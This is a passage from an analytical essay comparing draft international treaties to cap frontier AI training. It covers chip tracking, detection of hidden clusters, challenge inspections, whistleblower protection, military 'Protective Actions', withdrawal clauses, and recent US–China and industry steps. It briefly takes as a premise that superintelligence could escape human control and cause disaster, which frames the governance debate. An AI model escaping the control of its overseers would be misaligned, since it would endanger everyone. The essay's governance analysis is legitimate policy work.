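The risk may depend heavily on who does the training and how often, which the other half of the dilemma leaves out. Suppose, for illustration, that each run above the cap has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If ten companies each did three such runs a year, the chance of a disaster within a year would be about 26%. If one laboratory did a single run a year, the chance would be 1%, and caution might reduce it further. But even at 1% a year, the chance over twenty years would be about 18%. And if superintelligence built with current methods would certainly escape control,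 as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a single laboratory that built it would be enough to cause a disaster.

MAGIC's best protection is its rule that it must prove one model safe before building a stronger one. Nobody can currently prove even existing models safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs they have in mind. Taken literally, the rule would keep MAGIC at its first step for years, and its staff or member states might grow impatient and accept weaker evidence. An upper limit like Bilge's would help, as would requiring approval for each step from people who don't work for the laboratory and whose governments wouldn't profit from its models.

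With such conditions, MAGIC, like MIRI's plan, would not allow a more powerful model until alignment research had advanced a great deal. But MAGIC would already have the staff, the chips and the legal right to build one, so a government that wanted to go faster would only have to change the laboratory's rules.

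## Would undeclared clusters be found, and what would follow?

Anyone planning a forbidden training run has a good reason not to declare the chips. Outsiders would probably notice a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they would have little chance of noticing one with 17, which is enough to require registration under MIRI's draft. The drafts also differ on what could happen once somebody finds a hidden site, from a company losing its licence to one country bombing another's data centre.

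### Which task fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Governments have to prevent prohibited uses of chips at registered sites, bring every new chip into a registered site, and find existing undeclared chips. They sorted the measures in eight proposals by task, leaving out consumer graphics cards. Of the 34 types of measure they list, 15 deal with chips at registered sites, 11 with new chips and 8 with undeclared chips.

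Two of the drafts, Aguirre's essay and the Pause Button framework, include no method for finding hidden chips. The framework provides for short-notice inspections of suspected sites, but inspectors would first need to know where to go. *A Narrow Path* relies on satellites, aircraft and electricity monitoring. Of the four drafts compared, only MIRI's adds interviews and whistleblowers.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to stay manageable even if governments must control very small clusters, because in the worst case governments can switch off known sites and halt chip production. Hidden chips become harder to find as clusters get smaller, so they expect that task to fail first. They don't conclude that research should focus on it, because progress there may also be the hardest to make.

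If governments succeed in tracking new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, because a secret stock could no longer grow and its chips would wear out or become obsolete within a few years. The greatest danger therefore comes at the start, from chips that companies sold before tracking began.

### How many chips are missing?

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

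Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the chips, or three million, although it looked only for large facilities.

The million missing chips set a loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Together they would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so they would be hard to hide in one place. They would be much less conspicuous if divided among a hundred sites, and each site could still reach MIRI's hard cap of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours at the speed MIRI assumes.

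### What outsiders can see

Satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site of that size needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, but the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building is unusual.

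The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with a timetable from Scher and colleagues' report. The timetable starts on the day the agreement takes effect.

| H100-equivalents | What an outsider might notice | Time to MIRI's hard cap | When MIRI expects registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Large transmission lines and cooling plant | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment | 28 hours | Day 1 |
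| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | Almost nothing | 2 years | Year 2 |

The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it rests on a single open analysis by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier would recognise a site of 5,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this problem and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research can.

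The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a cluster. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 would reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months, so it could exceed even the loosest proposed cap.

Electricity records could narrow the search, because data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. The records come from utilities, and a government hiding a cluster could refuse to share them.

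### Looking for small clusters

MIRI's registration threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, but satellites can reliably detect only clusters of 10,000 or more. For most sizes in between, governments would have to find clusters through records and information from people.

Scher and colleagues would start by requiring every chip owner to report. Officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip companies, server makers and distributors, and would interview the technicians who build and maintain data centres. To win over reluctant owners, governments could buy their chips or offer cheap electricity at a monitored site. They could also buy broken chips to prevent secret repairs. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

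These methods should work reasonably well on universities and companies that bought their chips openly and don't want to risk prosecution. The timetable also makes sense, because governments would find clusters of each size at about the time those clusters could first reach the hard cap. But it conflicts with Article V of the same draft, which gives states 120 days to list all their clusters, including the smallest. The timetable seems to imply that states will miss that deadline by many months.

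### When the government is the suspect

Mandatory reporting, police work and compensation depend on the government wanting to find the chips. Scher and colleagues concede that gathering chips at monitored sites may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines the process.

Foreign inspectors could check samples of the sales records. Even a classified project probably bought its chips through ordinary channels at some point, so the purchases may have left a trace. But the check works better for the country where the seller is based. The United States could find out what NVIDIA had sold directly to Chinese buyers, while China would have to trust American records of sales to American agencies. The reverse would be true for Huawei's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this problem of mutual checking out of their analysis.

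A secret government site with 1,000 H100s would therefore have a fair chance of going unnoticed, unless somebody inside the project revealed it. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30 times MIRI's hard cap and roughly nine times what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. That total would be far below a cap of 10^27.

### Protecting people who talk

Article X of MIRI's draft protects anyone who, in good faith, provides credible information about hidden chips, forbidden training or false declarations. It also covers relatives and close associates who help or are at risk. Nobody may dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison them for it, and confidentiality agreements don't apply to such reports. Members would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and help them travel safely.

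The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable rule, so an informant depends on national law for protection. The asylum provision has some precedent in a 1992 American law, which offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union who had expertise in weapons or other high technology.

Two duties in Article X conflict, however, in a way that could endanger whistleblowers. The technical body must protect a whistleblower's identity, but it must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer told the technical body about a secret military cluster, it would have to send the report to Beijing. Even without a name, the details might reveal who had written it. The engineer would be safer reporting directly to another country's government, which the draft also allows. Negotiators should exempt reports that accuse the United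 States or China from the sharing rule.

Scher and colleagues are unsure about paying whistleblowers, because people might see it as paying citizens to betray their country. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million. A secret state project wouldn't produce a fine to share, so governments would have to fund the rewards themselves.

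Money and asylum are of little use to potential informants who can't contact anyone outside. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews with staff as a partial solution. This works at declared sites, but inspectors can't interview staff at sites they don't know about. Satellites stop being useful for finding smaller sites, which also have fewer employees who could inform.

### Inspecting a suspected site

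Suppose sales records and a tip from an electrician point to an undeclared cluster in a warehouse. Under MIRI's draft, any member could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. To approve one, the Council would need credible information and the agreement of both its members, the United States and China. The host country would then have to open the warehouse within 24 hours. Until it did, officials from a member country could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

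The host country and the country that asked for the inspection must both approve the inspectors, who may report only information relevant to the agreement. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit. Twenty inspections are probably enough to follow up on strong leads, but they are too few to search thousands of ordinary buildings for a container's worth of chips.

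Although a 24-hour wait is short by diplomatic standards, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete most of a training run at MIRI's hard cap before the inspectors got in. The inspectors would still find the chips, because nobody could in one day remove the 1,250 servers that hold them while officials watched the gate.

The bigger weakness is that the United States and China can each veto an inspection of their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a suspected country can't block a challenge inspection alone. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

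MIRI's draft could get a similar result by denying the suspected member a vote. With only two members on the Council, each could then inspect the other whenever it had credible information, up to the yearly limit. The United States might not accept that, since the American law that implements the chemical weapons treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

Without an inspection, the two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence services. Under the draft, members promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring, and not to deliberately conceal things from that monitoring. A refusal to allow an inspection would also be some evidence of a hidden cluster, since a country with an empty warehouse has less reason to keep inspectors out. But the country refusing might be protecting an unrelated military secret, and its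 rival would have to decide what to do without knowing the reason.

### Penalties for companies and countries

Most of the penalties in the other drafts apply to companies. In ControlAI's plans, they range from loss of a licence to criminal charges and dissolution. Aguirre's plan and the Pause Button framework would also let an authority stop a violator's chips, but only if the chips had the necessary hardware. Anyone building a secret cluster would prefer chips without it. The company penalties also depend on a government that wants to enforce the rules.

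Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council can investigate a complaint that isn't resolved within the first few days. If it finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures. But the Council decides by consensus, so it could punish a country such as Brazil but not the United States or China.

Other countries could still restrict trade, freeze assets or refuse visas on their own. They could appeal to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China have vetoes there too. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that great powers would face only minor material consequences and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A secret site wouldn't damage a government's reputation until somebody found it, so the strength of this incentive depends on the detection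 methods.

### Protective Actions

Article XII of MIRI's draft authorises "Protective Actions" to prevent superintelligence. They include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. To act, a member needs credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, but it doesn't need the Executive Council's permission. The target can be another member or a country that never joined.

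The article also limits Protective Actions. Except in emergencies, members must try sanctions and diplomacy first. A Protective Action must be necessary and proportionate, minimise harm to civilians where practical, and end once the threat is gone. The attacking country must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the threat as a pretext for regime change or taking territory, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

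These limits on attacks are weak. MIRI's draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its training limits aims at superintelligence, so a hidden run costing about a million dollars could meet the first condition for an attack. Since 10,000 H100s could finish that run in 28 hours, the attacker could also call it an emergency and skip the sanctions. The main remaining restraint is proportionality, which the attacker judges first. If the attacker is the United States or China, it can then veto any finding against itself.

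The evidence could also be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that nobody found. A warehouse of servers would be at least as easy to misjudge, because neither its chips nor its power supply shows what the software is for.

Countries outside the agreement have the strongest objection, since they never accepted its limits. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Treating an unfinished computer program as grounds for self-defence would be a big step. One reader of the proposal thought it politically wild for members to regulate non-members, and expected governments that don't share the fear of superintelligence to see this as a power grab.

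Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments would act whether or not a treaty mentioned such action. They hope that writing the threat down will make it more credible and restrict how states carry it out. MIRI also presents the inspections, dispute procedure and withdrawal rules as alternatives to military conflict. This is a reasonable defence of the limits, but the article also has members promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions or treat them as provocative, which would make attacks on weaker countries politically easier.

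As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. China, which has them, would be unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate if American missiles hit one of its data centres.

### Would a treaty need the threat of force?

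*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", but argues that a treaty probably wouldn't need such enforcement. If leaders understood that a race to superintelligence endangered everyone, including the winner, they would have no reason to cheat as long as they trusted their rivals not to. The prospect of conflict might be enough to deter any who were still tempted.

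MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that not everyone would be deterred. It describes a plausible future in which either the United States or China is fairly sure that superintelligence would be fatal, the other is only worried, and some companies and governments still expect to win unlimited wealth and power. The essay therefore compares the agreement to a wartime alliance meant to defeat a threat and not just discourage it, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany.

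An agreement can't depend on every leader sharing the same fear, as MIRI says, but an alliance against outsiders works only if its two leading members stay on the same side. If one of those two doesn't share the fear, the comparison with an alliance doesn't help, because the alliance would have to fight its own strongest partner.

MIRI expects the agreement to restrain smaller countries mainly by keeping chips away from them. In a post defending the draft, MIRI argues that non-members couldn't replace their ageing chips and would struggle to train large models. Members could offer them technical help and access to monitored clusters if they joined, and ban imports of their AI services if they didn't. MIRI also acknowledges that if one country appeared to be racing towards superintelligence and the others weren't sure they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

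### Leaving the agreement

A government that suspects a rival of cheating but can't get an inspection might withdraw from the agreement. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, although the treaty was meant to last indefinitely.

MIRI's draft lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The member must give 12 months' notice and use that time to make itself unable to build dangerous AI, by destroying its registered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or moving them to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

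Without the withdrawal terms, a country could build up a chip industry as a member and leave with the chips. But the terms depend on cooperation from a government that has already decided to stop cooperating. If the United States withdrew, it would have to dismantle most of the world's AI computing capacity or move it somewhere China accepted, and it would almost certainly refuse.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Either would make withdrawal much harder, but would also give a rival or host country enormous leverage over members that had done nothing wrong.

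Finke recommends only four months' notice because of a different danger. In Finke's example, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that wanted to stay ahead would need to be free of the agreement within that time. Four months is shorter than about 70% of the notice periods in an earlier study of 86 international agreements.

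Finke's notice period protects members from falling behind an outsider, while MIRI's protects all other countries from a member that leaves. If the drafters are right about superintelligence, MIRI's purpose matters more, because a country that resumes large training runs endangers the whole world. But governments may not join an agreement they can leave only by giving up their AI industry.

Omitting a withdrawal clause wouldn't reliably keep members in. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a non-member's realistic chance of overtaking the members could qualify. The United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

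Finke also proposes planning how the restrictions could end, which would give members less reason to leave early. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming AI development. A government that disliked the cap could then wait for that decision, though AI companies that expected the limits to end might use the time to prepare to race.

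## How could states get from today's rules to such an agreement?

No government is publicly negotiating any of the six drafts. The closest things to them are a few laws that make AI developers disclose how they manage risk, early talks between the United States and China, and proposals from AI companies to slow down. The drafters disagree about what should come next, mainly whether countries should pass strict laws of their own before negotiating with each other.

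### What current laws require

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the main laws. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after learning that it will. Companies plan such runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive before training starts. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

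California's SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar and take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

| Law | Who must report | What they disclose | When and to whom |
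|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | That the model passes the threshold; serious incidents | Commission, within two weeks for the threshold |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for large companies | Safety framework; risks from internal use; critical incidents | Public for the framework; state emergency office every quarter for internal risks and within 15 days for incidents |
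| New York RAISE Act | Large developers above 10^26 FLOP | Safety framework; critical incidents | Public for the framework; state financial regulator within 72 hours for incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safety practices, which outsiders audit | Audits every year from 2028 |

Suppose a large company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. At MIRI's price, the run costs about $200 million, and 100,000 H100s finish it in 23 days. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the European Commission of the run. California and New York see the company's general safety framework but don't require notice of this run. Nobody has to approve the run, although it uses 200 times as much compute as MIRI's hard cap allows. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market, but the company could still use it elsewhere. In New York, the fine for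 a first violation is at most $1 million, about half a percent of the cost of the run.

These laws regulate developers, so a company that only rents out chips doesn't have to declare them. None of the laws sets up an international register of clusters or lets foreign inspectors into a data centre. The most similar provisions in the drafts are the registration rule in *Keep the Future Human*, which also starts at 10^25 FLOP, and the audits in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

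### Three routes to a treaty

Scher and colleagues describe six stages that could lead to MIRI's agreement. They call this a hypothetical path and not a recommendation, and they give no dates.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. Among other things, they promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
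2. Senior officials get secure channels to each other. Each year the two governments confidentially report their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the locations of data centres. They also give each other advance notice of training runs above an agreed size.
3. Voluntary openness turns into commitments that each side can check. The two countries test ways of verifying chip use and lead negotiations on the cap, the chip rules and the research limits.
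4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on alignment and on problems such as economic disruption and the concentration of power.
6. Once those problems are solved, countries build superintelligence safely.

The second stage is demanding because it would give each government a list of the other's important data centres before either had accepted any limit on training. That list would make up a large part of the treaty's register. But the reports would leave out model parameters and algorithms, so they would expose fewer trade secrets than the full agreement.

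Scher and colleagues also want governments to prepare at home before the agreement starts by locating their clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, readying buildings to receive chips from smaller sites, and training staff. They want governments to avoid building secret data centres, because these would make a later declaration much harder to believe.

ControlAI's route starts with national law. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 governments agreed to intervene in AI development that posed severe risks, but ControlAI points out that companies' commitments are still voluntary. Its proposed licensing system would make them compulsory in one country after another, and a treaty would follow. Each legislature can act without waiting for China or the United States. But the first country to act bears the burden alone, and its companies may train their models abroad.

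Aguirre would start with the United States because of its influence over the chip industry. In the sample plan in Keep the Future Human, the president asks companies not to start training runs above 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies based or doing business in the United States, and anyone using chips made there. TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, which limits the last group. The United States encourages other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they don't.

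Within about a year, American regulators would start registering large training runs and impose rules on chip makers. The United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency. Members would restrict chip exports to non-members and could get technical help in managing their AI systems. In the last step, the agency and the members would agree on legally binding limits. The agency could later lower these limits, or raise them if there were strong enough proof of safety.

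Belfield has a similar plan, but would make chip imports depend on good regulation. An international agency would certify each country's rules for advanced AI, and countries without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips. This gives governments a reason to regulate before they have agreed on a cap. The plan would have much less effect on China if China can make enough chips of its own.

### What the United States and China have agreed

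The United States and China have taken a few steps that resemble MIRI's first two stages. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, which some people compare to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

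The name of the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is misleading. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Even a chatbot would count as "super intelligence" under that definition, so the name doesn't commit either government to discussing AI that is smarter than people, let alone to preventing it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,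 Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

A joint declaration with a published list of promises would match MIRI's first stage, but the Shenzhen guardrails have not been written down and so don't yet match it. At the same gathering, Trump also said that the United States opposed global regulation that could hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's call commits China to little, since China has not offered to open its data centres either. But of the two leaders, only Trump has openly rejected the kind of agreement the drafters want.

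### What AI companies and their staff have proposed

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 of them eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools would make a slowdown possible, but the employees did not ask for one or propose a cap. Their request is closest to the verification research in MIRI's first stage.

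*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) responds to that request with 23 recommendations. One is that the United States use its dialogue with China, which now lacks content, to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it includes voluntary internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.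 Even a binding accord would have company audits like those in the Conditional treaty but lack that treaty's main provision, a halt when the risk gets too high.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has gone further than the accord. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

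The power to block training is the part closest to the drafts, since ControlAI's regulator and MIRI's inspectors could also refuse a run. But Amodei's version has no fixed cap and would depend on a judgement about risk that MIRI considers unreliable. The waiting period has the same purpose as ControlAI's ban on AI that improves AI, but would only delay such AI.

Anthropic has also acted on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. Amodei, the company's CEO, calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities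 by only two or three days.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development, and its leaders have suggested using perplexity to measure how far models have advanced.

| Step | Closest provision in the drafts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Secure channels in MIRI's second stage | Notice of training runs, data centre locations, any limit |
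| Shenzhen guardrails | Joint declaration in MIRI's first stage | A published text |
| White House accord | Company audits in the Conditional treaty | Legal force, a halt |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Verification research in MIRI's first stage | A cap, a date for using the tools |
| Amodei's outline | ControlAI's licences, MIRI's power to refuse a run | A fixed cap, a chip register, foreign inspectors |

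### Could the United States go first?

The week after the July letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four rules that the United States could adopt without waiting for China.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their chips to serve customers. A second option would let training continue but reserve, for example, 70% of a company's computation for customers and 25% for safety research that it must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A company with 100,000 H100s could then use only 5,000 of them for a new model, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 234 days instead of 12. But unlike a cap on total computation, this limit loosens whenever the company buys more chips.

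Under the third rule, companies could use an AI in their research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. This resembles Amodei's waiting period but is at least three times as long. Under the fourth, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, with a limit of around 1% a month, which the group admits is enormous. If three companies each ran at that limit for 17 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 40%. The group considers this an improvement only because it estimates a 75% chance if the same companies went at full speed.

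These rules would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

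American law is a more immediate obstacle. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require companies to slow down, but one reader of its post replied that no federal statute explicitly covers training runs or caps on capability. The president could try emergency economic powers, but the Supreme Court has ruled that these don't authorise peacetime tariffs, which makes a new use of them risky. Using the Defense Production Act to restrict data centres would be just as novel, because the act is meant to increase production.

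This objection also applies to Aguirre's plan, which relies on an executive order or an existing agency for its American rules. His registration rule has a stronger legal basis than a cap would, because the 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to collect reports from developers but not to forbid a run.

One reader estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, counting the time to pass it, fund an agency, write the details and survive lawsuits. If that process started in August 2026, the rule would take effect in 2030 at the earliest. At the time, the AI Futures Project used its own model to forecast that AI would fully automate coding by June 2028, and it has since moved its forecasts earlier. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a law written that quickly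 needs a crisis first, and the drafters want the agreement in place before one happens.

### Do small steps lead to a treaty?

Small steps can help train the inspectors a treaty would need and teach governments which measurements of a data centre they can trust. Reliable methods could take years to develop, so work that starts during a weak agreement may be ready for a strong one. National laws also create regulators who know how to read a training plan, and Belfield's agency could gradually align their rules. If an accident then changed public opinion, negotiators could build on this work.

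But a small step can also give leaders a reason to go no further. A government can point to a dialogue, and a company to its evaluators, without accepting any limit. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank examiners, because banks obey examiners under threat of serious government penalties. An AI company that invited evaluators in voluntarily can ask them to leave when their findings would cost it money. Amodei's proposed law would fix this by making access compulsory, so the objection applies mainly to what Anthropic does until such a law passes.

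Weak rules can also be hard to replace. A lenient federal law might override stricter state laws, so Amodei wants it to set minimum requirements that states can exceed. The same problem exists internationally. Scher and colleagues note that countries have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. If a first AI treaty set a high cap and required every member's consent to lower it, the cap might stay high. The better drafts avoid this by letting an agency or council change the numbers without a new treaty.

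In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei about how much a domestic slowdown can achieve. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so only an international deal can provide enough time. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement such as MIRI's. If talks failed and China raced ahead, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

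If Amodei is right about the science, strict national laws might be enough and a treaty could wait, but if Lifland is right, those laws help only as preparation for one. Nobody can settle this yet. Preparing for a treaty that turns out to be unnecessary would waste some money and diplomatic effort, but if governments need one and haven't prepared, chips may have spread too widely for anyone to track.

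Chip exports may be the hardest point to agree on. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and Washington tightened those controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. MIRI and Aguirre would both use access to chips to persuade countries to join, and under MIRI's draft China could normally buy chips from other members if it joined. The controls preserve the American lead and give Washington something to trade. But if Washington will never relax them, China has less to gain from accepting inspections and more reason to build a separate chip industry, which would make a treaty hard to enforce.

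A useful next step would be for the two governments to use their new channel to give each other advance notice of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Few companies do runs of that size, and the notice could leave out code and data. The US government would need a way to learn about these runs before it could promise China notice of them. No federal law has required American developers to report them since the government rescinded the 2023 order, so Washington would have to rely on voluntary reports or pass a reporting law.
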